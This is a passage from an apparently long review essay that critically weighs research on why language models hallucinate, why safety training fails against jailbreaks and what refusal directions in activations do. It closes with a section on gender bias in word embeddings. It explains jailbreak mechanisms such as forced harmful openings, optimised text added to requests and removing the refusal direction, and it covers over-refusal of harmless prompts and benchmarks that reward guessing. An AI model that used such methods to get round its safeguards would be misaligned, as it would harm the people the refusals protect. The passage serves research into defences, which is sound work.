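Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the two models. The methods that rely on signs of a model's uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 2 to 4 per cent of the persistent ones. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20 per cent of the persistent errors, far more than any other type of method, but an even larger share of the recoverable ones.

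That last result is some evidence against the missing-knowledge explanation, which implies that outside facts will help most where the model lacks them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods may not have supplied the particular facts that were missing. If so, the low success rate on persistent errors is weak evidence about what causes them.

The gap between recoverable and persistent errors is also partly a result of how the two are defined. Asking again with one of the test's own paraphrases would correct a typical recoverable error about one time in seven, but would never correct a persistent one. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that use no paraphrases. But an error is presumably easier to fix by any method if the model sometimes answers the question correctly, so the two groups may be the easier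 and harder ends of a single scale.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that hallucination detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty. Before they added the invitation to admit ignorance, seven uncertainty-based detectors gave average scores of 0.61 to cases of uncertainty, 0.54 to persistent errors and 0.43 to recoverable ones, though scores varied widely between detectors. After they added it, the averages were 0.57, 0.42 and 0.42, and the detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors.

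This conclusion depends on how the questions were labeled. A question belongs to the uncertain group if the model expressed doubt in any attempt, even if the original answer, which the detector examined, was confident and wrong. The invitation moved most of the persistent errors into the uncertain group without changing the original answers, so nearly all the uncertain cases in the second comparison must have started as confident falsehoods. A detector that flags them has found false answers that the model gave confidently but doubted in another attempt, which looks more like a success than a mistake.

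### Rare facts and the reward for guessing

A gap in a model's knowledge would do little harm if the model answered "I don't know". To explain why it guesses instead, Kalai and colleagues combine a theorem about pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with an argument about the benchmarks developers use afterwards.

The theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next birthday statement then has about a one-in-five chance of concerning someone whose birthday has not appeared at all. For those people, a model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

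error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates above a certain threshold and the share of those statements in real text. With *s* = 0.2, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 per cent. With only 1,000 examples, the correction for sample size exceeds 2, so the formula gives no positive lower bound on the error rate.

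The proof allows a model to avoid errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would fit ordinary text badly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but later training can raise it again, so Kalai and colleagues regard hallucinations as inevitable only in base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble it, and they expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail.

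"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not attribute every hallucination to rare facts. In one of its examples, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step, counted correctly. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, so searching for documents would not have helped.

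After pretraining, developers train models further and compare them on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30 per cent confident expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should guess. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold *t* stated in the question. At confidence *p*, the expected score for answering is then

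p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which does not fit their formula.) Guessing at 30 per cent confidence now brings 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, while answering at 80 per cent brings 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

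The theorem holds under its assumptions and the arithmetic about guessing is correct, but experiments are needed to show how much either explains about deployed models. To test the theorem, researchers can compare error rates with the share of facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study of this relationship by Miao and Kearns. To test the grading argument, researchers could train copies of one model under the two scoring rules. The penalty would probably make false answers rarer, but the experiment would also have to show whether this was a selective correction or only a threshold shift. Researchers could check this by comparing right and wrong answers across several values of *t*, as Kalai and colleagues suggest.

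The experiments by Kim and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When an instruction invited the models to admit ignorance, most of the errors classed as persistent no longer fit that category. The models could therefore often express doubt but did not do so unprompted, as we would expect if the grading argument is correct. However, a model might also behave this way because people seldom write "I don't know" in the texts it learned from, so the result does not establish which explanation is right.

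### Four kinds of error and three remedies

If hallucinations have several causes, a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,448 items designed to separate four kinds of failure. A model may have stored a wrong or outdated fact, lack the fact altogether, reason badly from facts it has, or ignore an instruction. The items on missing knowledge cover things like recent news, private information and invented entities. The paper's "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the model's score, so a wrong sum or a text of the wrong length also counts as a hallucination.

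Of the 24 models tested, 23 had their lowest rate on missing knowledge. GPT-5.2, for example, had a rate of 5.6 per cent on missing knowledge and 24.7 per cent on reasoning. The rates depend on how hard the items of each kind are, so a low rate does not mean that missing knowledge is a minor cause of errors in everyday use.

Wu and colleagues tried three common mitigation strategies on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, switched to the version of the model tuned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned the model on solutions to mathematical problems. These are the hallucination rates in per cent, with one worked example in the prompt unless the column heading gives another number:

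| Kind of failure | Original model | No examples | Three examples | Instruction tuning | Reasoning tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong stored facts | 43.15 | 43.88 | 43.04 | 38.61 | 67.02 |
| Missing facts | 11.95 | 13.28 | 11.79 | 11.78 | 29.56 |
| Instructions | 35.28 | 35.53 | 35.03 | 33.76 | 61.87 |
| Mathematics | 94.99 | 95.71 | 94.81 | 95.17 | 89.09 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that no strategy brought stable improvements across all four kinds, and that the results show a trade-off. The first conclusion is fair. Although three examples lowered every rate, none fell by more than 0.25 points. The evidence for a trade-off is weaker. Instruction tuning reduced errors from wrong stored facts by 4.5 points, and the supposed downside was a 0.18-point rise in mathematics, which is one of PRISM's 559 mathematics questions.

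Reasoning tuning improved mathematics by 5.9 points but made the other three rates worse by 18 to 27 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that strengthening reasoning may weaken a model's use of its knowledge and its attention to instructions. But the training set contained only mathematical problems, and training on such a narrow set could have damaged the model's other abilities whether or not the examples taught reasoning. Fine-tuning another copy on an equally narrow set without reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

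## Jailbreaks and the explanations of weak refusal training

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Many researchers also use the word for attacks in which someone controls the start of the model's answer or trains the model further.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), an influential early paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and write fluent text as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may be able to answer a request in a form that its safety training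 didn't cover. Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new jailbreaks, which worked on leading models of the time. That is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known jailbreaks, but an attack, like a mitigation method, can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it.

Later explanations were more specific, and researchers have tested two of them directly. One is that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response, and the other is that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations.

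### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that many jailbreaks share a cause, which they called shallow alignment. If safety training has taught a model little more than to open with "I cannot", the model will behave as if it had no safety training once anything gets it past those words.

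To measure depth, they took 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer from another model. At every position *k* in the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model:

D_k = D(p_trained(· | x, y_1 … y_k−1) ‖ p_base(· | x, y_1 … y_k−1))

Here *x* is the instruction, *y* is the harmful answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models gave each next token much the same probability as the base models did.

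Some of this pattern may have little to do with safety. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that in general, base models and their chat versions also differ less as a response goes on. Learning to answer as an assistant would probably change a model's opening words most, whatever the request.

Their experiments with forced openings give stronger evidence. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1 per cent. For Gemma-7B it dropped from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. In the opposite test, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue a harmful answer. It produced harmful text in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of that answer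 and in 57.0 per cent when given the first forty.

### Training a model to recover

The remedy Qi and colleagues proposed was to train the model to recover from a bad start. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions. Half the time the model learned to refuse straight away, and half the time it learned to refuse after between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. These are the shares of harmful answers under three types of attack, in per cent:

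| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| harmful start, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| harmful start, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the method did change the factor it targeted. Many mitigation papers never check whether their method does this. It is still unclear whether the gain came from that change, since extra training on refusals might have helped at any point in the response.

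In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same harmful instructions and refusals but left out the harmful starts, as a control. This version still produced harmful text in 75.3 per cent of cases after a 25-token harmful start, compared with 3.8 per cent for a version trained with harmful starts. Including harmful starts in training clearly matters for attacks that use them. There is no such comparison for the optimised attacks. Their success rate on HEx-PHI was still about half its original level after the deeper training, so shallowness may explain only part of those failures.

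A model trained this way could also be refusing more requests of every kind. Qi and colleagues found that its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent, but models rarely refuse such instructions anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder check using XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A Gemma-2-9B model with the deeper training refused 12.8 per cent of these prompts, against 14.0 per cent for the unmodified model, so a general increase in refusals does not seem to explain the benefit.

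### Defences that share the premise

Developers can also respond to shallow alignment by protecting the first few tokens of a response instead of extending the training beyond them. SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues published earlier in 2024, raises the probability of refusal phrases at those tokens. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that resists changes to the first five tokens 5 to 20 times more strongly than changes to later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, compared with 4.6 per cent when this method was used.

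*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adopts both the explanation and the measurement. Its method trains models in stages, and the paper measures how strongly this training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Averaged over three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard training. The paper attributes the method's better resistance to harmful starts to this deeper suppression.

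That reading is doubtful, because the method strengthened suppression at almost every position. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard training, and suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as large. Relative to its overall strength, the new training was therefore no deeper than the old. Stronger training of any kind might have produced the same resistance. A test of the claim about depth would compare two models with equal total suppression distributed differently over the response.

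### Safety signals later in the response

Zhang and colleagues accept that refusals are shallow but argue that the model's recognition of harm goes deeper. They tested much longer harmful starts. After a harmful start of 25 tokens, the refusal rates of several open models on AdvBench had fallen from nearly 100 to below 10 per cent. After 500 tokens, the Gemma model with deeper training still refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the unmodified Gemma model almost never did. They conclude that deeper training only moves the point at which the model fails. But Qi and colleagues had trained on harmful starts of at most 100 tokens, so the refusals after 500 could also be seen as fairly good generalisation.

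They then inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. This often made the model refuse, and most well-aligned models refused more than 95 per cent of the time at every depth tested. A simple linear classifier using the activations at the inserted marker separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy, while the same kind of classifier did worse on the last token the model had written. A defence based on the classifier stopped nearly all harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms on harmless tasks.

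The inserted marker makes the middle of a response look like the start of a new one, which is where a shallowly trained model has learned to refuse, so the return of refusals is what Qi and colleagues would have predicted from shallow alignment. The classifier shows that information about harm is available deep into a response, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can pick up information that the model never uses. Some of this information may also be knowledge about the topic from pretraining. Running the same classifier on base models would show how much safety training contributes.

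In DeepSeek's model, inserting the marker restored refusals less reliably than in better-aligned models, yet the classifier still recognised harmful responses almost perfectly. The model had the information but did not reliably use it, so a remedy that improved its recognition of harm would target the wrong problem.

### The pull of a response already under way

Lyu and colleagues attribute shallow safety training to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue the kind of text it has begun. A base model that reads "I cannot fulfil" can already complete the refusal, so it has little left to learn from safety training about the later tokens.

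The arithmetic of fine-tuning makes this plausible. When a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, training pushes that token's logit up by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is 0.9 for an unexpected token with *p* = 0.1, but only 0.01 for one with *p* = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general version. If the base model gives every later token of the response a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the next-token probabilities there is smaller than

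C · √(2ε)

where *C* limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14 *C*. From this they derive that ordinary safety training, with small enough steps, leaves the later probabilities close to those of the base model.

However, when Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in two Llama base models, the average for later tokens was around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is *C*, so it restricts nothing, and the average push on a later token would still be half the maximum. They acknowledge that their measurements support only a softer version of the assumption. The effect probably exists, but the proof does not show that it is strong enough to cause the shallowness seen in real models.

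Their second argument rests on an experiment. If the underlying problem is that models continue harmful text, it should not matter much where in the response that text appears. They therefore inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to produce harmful text more than 75 per cent of the time. Protecting the opening of a response cannot prevent this, because these responses already opened with a proper refusal.

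They also compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ranges give the percentage of harmful responses for passages of 25 to 100 tokens:

| Training examples | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| refusals only | 75.3–84.3 | 76.6–85.8 |
| refusals after a harmful start | 3.8–20.9 | 18.4–34.3 |
| refusals after a harmful interruption | 6.5–21.2 | 2.7–5.9 |

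Lyu and colleagues write that training on harmful starts "transfers poorly" to interruptions. That description is too harsh, because the training cut the rate for the shortest passages from 76.6 to 18.4 per cent. Training on interruptions transferred better to harmful starts, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the interruptions came at random positions, which could include the very beginning, and the method selected the most difficult of 32 positions for each example.

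The wider explanation accounts for more than shallowness alone does, and it brings back one of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues named, the training to continue text fluently. It also risks explaining too much. Consistency sustains refusals as well as harmful answers, so the theory needs to predict when an interruption will overcome that consistency, which it does not yet do.

### One direction for refusal

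The activations at any point in a model form a list of several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space may correspond to a concept or a behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. At many places in a model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate. They then chose the candidate that worked best in a trial.

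"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested its explanation by intervention before anyone had built defences on it. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction from the activations made the models refuse harmful requests much less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction hardly changed scores for general knowledge and mathematics, but truthfulness scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

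"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" examines one jailbreak, a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. This connects the direction to a real failure, but only for one string and one small model.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their results suggests that other things matter too. After they removed the direction, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 per cent of harmful requests in one benchmark, but with only 4.4 per cent when it was also given its developer's standard safety instructions. The model could still use those instructions to produce safe answers without the direction. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call the work an existence proof and say the direction might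 represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

### A cause need not be the only cause

If an intervention on one component stops a model from refusing, then refusal depends on that component. It may also depend on others, just as a lamp needs both its cable and its bulb. Nor does the result show that jailbreaks usually work by disrupting that component. Similarly, if adding a direction makes a model refuse, other directions might also do so.

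Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more such components. They did not average activations but used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that control refusal when added or removed. The directions they found form a cone, which means that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. The basis directions *b* are at right angles to one another. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, though in smaller models many mixtures from the larger cones worked badly.

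Directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several directions approximately met this stricter standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together had more effect than removing one, and removing four or more had more effect than removing the original refusal direction. Removing several directions obtained by averaging at different layers brought no such improvement.

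This is good evidence that no single direction controls refusal. But the search rewarded any direction that produced the desired behaviour, so it could also have found directions that the model seldom uses. The target answers came from models steered with the original direction, which may have made the new directions more alike. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text in a prompt can suppress one of the independent directions, but only with text they had optimised partly for that purpose. It is not yet known how much each direction contributes to ordinary refusals.

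### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete, or beyond the model's abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

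They then added each direction in turn while the model responded to 100 requests it should refuse and 100 it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model got exactly half of each group right. With almost every direction, refusals rose towards 100 per cent in both groups and overall accuracy stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 per cent, which is a threshold shift like the one with contrastive decoding.

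The directions did affect the style of the refusals. One led to remarks about not being human, another to short expressions of confusion, and others to moral judgements or legal warnings. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control over whether the model refuses, with differences in how it refuses. To look for what the directions share, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger set was specific to one or a few. Steering with random features had much weaker effects, so an arbitrary disturbance does not produce the same result.

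Still, the similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because any two directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar refusal rates. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, leaving Qwen's refusal rates roughly unchanged at 50 and 47 per cent.

Removing the directions produced larger differences. Joad and colleagues counted how many originally refused requests the models no longer refused. In Gemma 2, no direction from a single category changed more than 14.1 per cent of these refusals, and most changed less than 2 per cent. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81.1 per cent in Gemma 2, 87.1 per cent in Qwen and 69.5 per cent in Llama 3.

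This result partly supports Arditi and colleagues, because a single direction again accounted for most refusals. But that direction averages over many kinds of refusal, and the direction for any one kind was a poor substitute for it. Whether refusal has "one direction" therefore depends partly on which requests researchers average over.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

To refuse a dangerous request, a model presumably has to recognise the danger and then act on it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for these two steps. They took the harmfulness direction from the tokens of the request and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. Interventions on the two directions had different effects. Under some jailbreaks, a model stopped refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful.

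In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Panickssery looked for a mechanism common to different types of jailbreak. They used one type to compute a direction in the model's activations that separates jailbroken requests from plain ones. Subtracting this direction also made quite different types of jailbreak less successful, which they took as a sign that these types may exploit a similar mechanism. They found that successful jailbreaks reduced how strongly the model's activations represented harmfulness.

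Transfer between types of jailbreak would be expected if they shared a cause, but it could also occur if each type worked in its own way. Joad and colleagues have since shown that many distinct directions can all push a model towards refusing, and a general push towards refusal would weaken every type of jailbreak. It could also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the effect on those requests matters as much as the effect on jailbreaks.

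The second finding seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found that a model can still recognise harm when a jailbreak succeeds. The two studies may be measuring different things. As Arditi and colleagues noted, a direction obtained by comparing harmful with harmless requests could represent either harm or refusal, so a jailbreak that only suppressed refusal might look like one that kept the model from recognising harm. It is also possible that some jailbreaks suppress refusal and others prevent recognition, in which case a defence that improves recognition would help against only some of them.

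### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked what information the decision to refuse depends on and found that the answer differed between models. In the main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests and copied the part of the activations that lies along a set of directions representing moral content from one request's run into the other's. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the difference in refusal transferred with it.

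In OLMo-3, copying more of these directions transferred more of the difference in moral judgement, up to 66 per cent. For refusal, the share levelled off at about 24 per cent, close to what a single harm direction achieved alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this model's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and make little use of its broader moral knowledge. With only 42 pairs, though, the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. In Llama 3.1, the shares were 85 per cent for refusal and 79 per cent for judgement, so its refusals seem to draw broadly on moral content. The results for Qwen 2.5 fell in between, but 19 pairs were too few for a firm conclusion.

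Removing the refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of moral judgements more in Llama than in OLMo-3. Llama's accuracy fell from 75 to 60.4 per cent, while removing random directions left it at about 74.7. OLMo-3's accuracy fell from 75 to 73 per cent. Describing the refusal direction as cleanly separate from a model's other abilities would fit OLMo-3 but not Llama.

Another experiment tested whether the harm direction affects models' moral judgements. Adding the direction reversed 33 per cent of the judgements by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 23 per cent of those by Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on Llama, Reblitz-Richardson matched the strength of the steering and compared the harm direction with random ones. The harm direction then reversed none of Llama's judgements and even pushed its replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on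 Qwen alone. The claim would be stronger if the Qwen result held up in the same comparison with random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction might change a model's replies. Even then, it would not show that the direction causes refusals, because the experiment measured only judgements.

### What defences change

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguished two ways that defences work. A safety shift lowers the threshold for refusing, while harmfulness discrimination is closer to a selective correction.

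They asked a vision-language model whether it would comply with each request or refuse, and read off the probability of refusal. They then used two measures. Mean shift is the change in the average refusal probability, calculated separately for harmful and for benign requests:

mean shift = average p(refuse) with the defence − average p(refuse) without it

Distance change measures how much the distance between the distributions of refusal probabilities for harmful and benign requests changes. They suggest measuring that distance with something like the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a defence raises the average refusal probability from 0.3 to 0.6 for harmful requests and from 0.1 to 0.4 for benign ones, both mean shifts are 0.3, and the model may only have become more cautious. Distance change can detect this, because a defence that raised all the probabilities without changing their order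 would leave the Jensen–Shannon divergence the same, apart from rounding.

Safety reminders in the prompt and changes to training or decoding mostly produced a safety shift. Having the model describe the image or state the intention behind the request before answering mostly improved discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. Adding noise to the input did little.

What a model says it would do is an imperfect guide to what it does, however. Across the defences, the correlation between refusal rates in this questionnaire and in actual answers was only 0.59. Long and colleagues also published results for actual answers, from which one can calculate d′, the measure of separation introduced for the yes-bias. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign requests that LLaVA-1.5 refused, with the implied d′ in brackets:

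| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, 7B | MM-SafetyBench, 13B | MOSSBench, 7B | MOSSBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 / 2 (0.5) | 10 / 3 (0.6) | 14 / 3 (0.8) | 30 / 4 (1.2) |
| example refusals and answers in the prompt | 15 / 3 (0.8) | 25 / 4 (1.1) | 37 / 5 (1.3) | 52 / 8 (1.5) |
| safety fine-tuning | 20 / 5 (0.8) | 13 / 2 (0.9) | 50 / 12 (1.2) | 49 / 12 (1.1) |
| describing the image first | 9 / 2 (0.7) | 12 / 3 (0.7) | 21 / 2 (1.2) | 27 / 6 (0.9) |
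| stating the intention first | 7 / 2 (0.6) | 11 / 4 (0.5) | 20 / 1 (1.5) | 26 / 3 (1.2) |

These values are rough because the models refused so few benign requests, but they do not fit the two labels well. Putting examples in the prompt counts as a safety shift, yet it raised d′ in all four columns. The two methods that are supposed to improve discrimination did so on the smaller model, but on the larger one they helped little or not at all, and in one case clearly reduced discrimination. A defence that makes a model more cautious can evidently also make it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, though this may depend on the model.

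The effect of safety fine-tuning varies with the model and the benchmark. On MM-SafetyBench, it raised the share of harmful requests refused from 6 to 20 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model but only from 10 to 13 per cent on the 13-billion one. On MOSSBench, it brought both models' refusal rates to about 50 per cent, from quite different starting points. A reader who saw only the MM-SafetyBench results might conclude that the larger model lacks the weakness that the training repairs. The effect of SafeDecoding, the defence that protects the first few tokens, also varied by benchmark. On the smaller model, it raised the refusal rate from 6 to 8 per cent on MM-SafetyBench and from 14 to 31 per cent on MOSSBench.

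The training data made an even larger difference. When Long and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on VLGuard, a dataset that emphasises refusals, it refused every harmful request in MM-SafetyBench and 91 per cent of the benign ones. With general instructions mixed in, it refused 97 per cent of the harmful requests and 57 per cent of the benign ones. That is far too cautious for practical use, but these rates imply a d′ of 1.7, higher than for any defence in the table. The model may have learned to recognise harm but set its threshold for refusal too low. It may instead have learned to separate the two groups by their appearance, since the harmful requests in this benchmark have their dangerous words printed at the bottom of the image and the benign ones come from a different dataset. On MOSSBench, the same training raised d′ only from 0.8 to 0.9.

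## Social bias and the belief that it sits in the pretrained model

Language models absorb stereotypes, along with grammar and facts, from text that people wrote. A model may link nurses with women and surgeons with men, or flag a harmless comment as abusive because it contains the word "gay". According to one long-lived explanation, the problem lies in the model's representation, the numbers it uses to stand for words. On this view, any system built on a biased representation inherits the bias, so removing the bias from the representation should remove it from the whole system. Researchers first applied this explanation to word embeddings, then to pretrained models that developers fine-tune, and later to large models that people adapt with only a prompt.

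### A gender direction in word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers that depends on which other words appear near it in a large collection of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can capture a relation. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News and found that "man" minus "woman" also roughly equalled "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

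"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker? Debiasing Word Embeddings" took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and computed the difference between the word vectors in each pair. One direction accounted for most of the variation among these differences, and the paper called it the gender direction. Like the refusal direction, it is a linear account of something complicated. Such directions track stereotypes to some extent, since the positions of occupations on a simpler axis from "she" to "he" correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were.

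The remedy removes this direction from every word that ought to be neutral. For a word vector *w* and a gender direction *g*, both of length 1, the new vector is

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The product w · g measures how far the word's vector extends along the gender direction. The formula subtracts that part and rescales the rest to length 1. In a two-dimensional example, let "she" be (1, 0), "he" (−1, 0) and g (1, 0). "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), so w · g is 0.6. Subtracting (0.6, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1). "Nurse" had a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and −0.6 to "he", and both are now zero.

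Bolukbasi and colleagues promised that people could use the cleaned embeddings "in applications without amplifying gender bias". They illustrated the danger with a hypothetical search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's when someone looks for a computer science student. Their evidence for the promise came from crowd workers' judgements and standard tests of embeddings.

### What survives the projection

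If the example also contains "receptionist" at (0.8, 0.6) and "captain" at (−0.6, −0.8), the formula turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each occupation is now as similar to "she" as to "he", but "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together and "captain" is still on the opposite side.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could affect the similarity between two neutral words, and called this indirect bias. By their measure, gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". But the measure compares two words' similarity with and without the gender direction. Once the projection has removed that direction, the measure is zero by definition, so it cannot detect any grouping that remains.

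Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for that grouping in two debiased embeddings. One came from the projection method. The other came from a method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains an embedding to collect gender information in a single coordinate that users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg ran three main tests:

- They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before debiasing and had an algorithm sort the 1,000 words into two clusters, without telling it anything about gender.
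- They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict the original leaning of another 4,000.
- They counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this share with the word's original bias.

| Test | Projection, before → after | Separate coordinate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
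| classifier accuracy | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| correlation with neighbours | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent on the first two tests. The methods had removed the quantity researchers used to measure bias but left most of the pattern in place. The third of the four links had failed, because the methods hardly changed the factor they were meant to change.

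Some of this grouping may have little to do with stereotypes. The words that leaned most strongly included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "teammates" and "knee surgery" on the other, and an algorithm could separate many such words by subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues had wanted to preserve associations among words about fashion or football. But Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program trained on past hiring decisions could use those associations to favour men. They did not build such a program, so their experiments show that the information was available but not how much harm it does.

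### Embedding scores and biased applications

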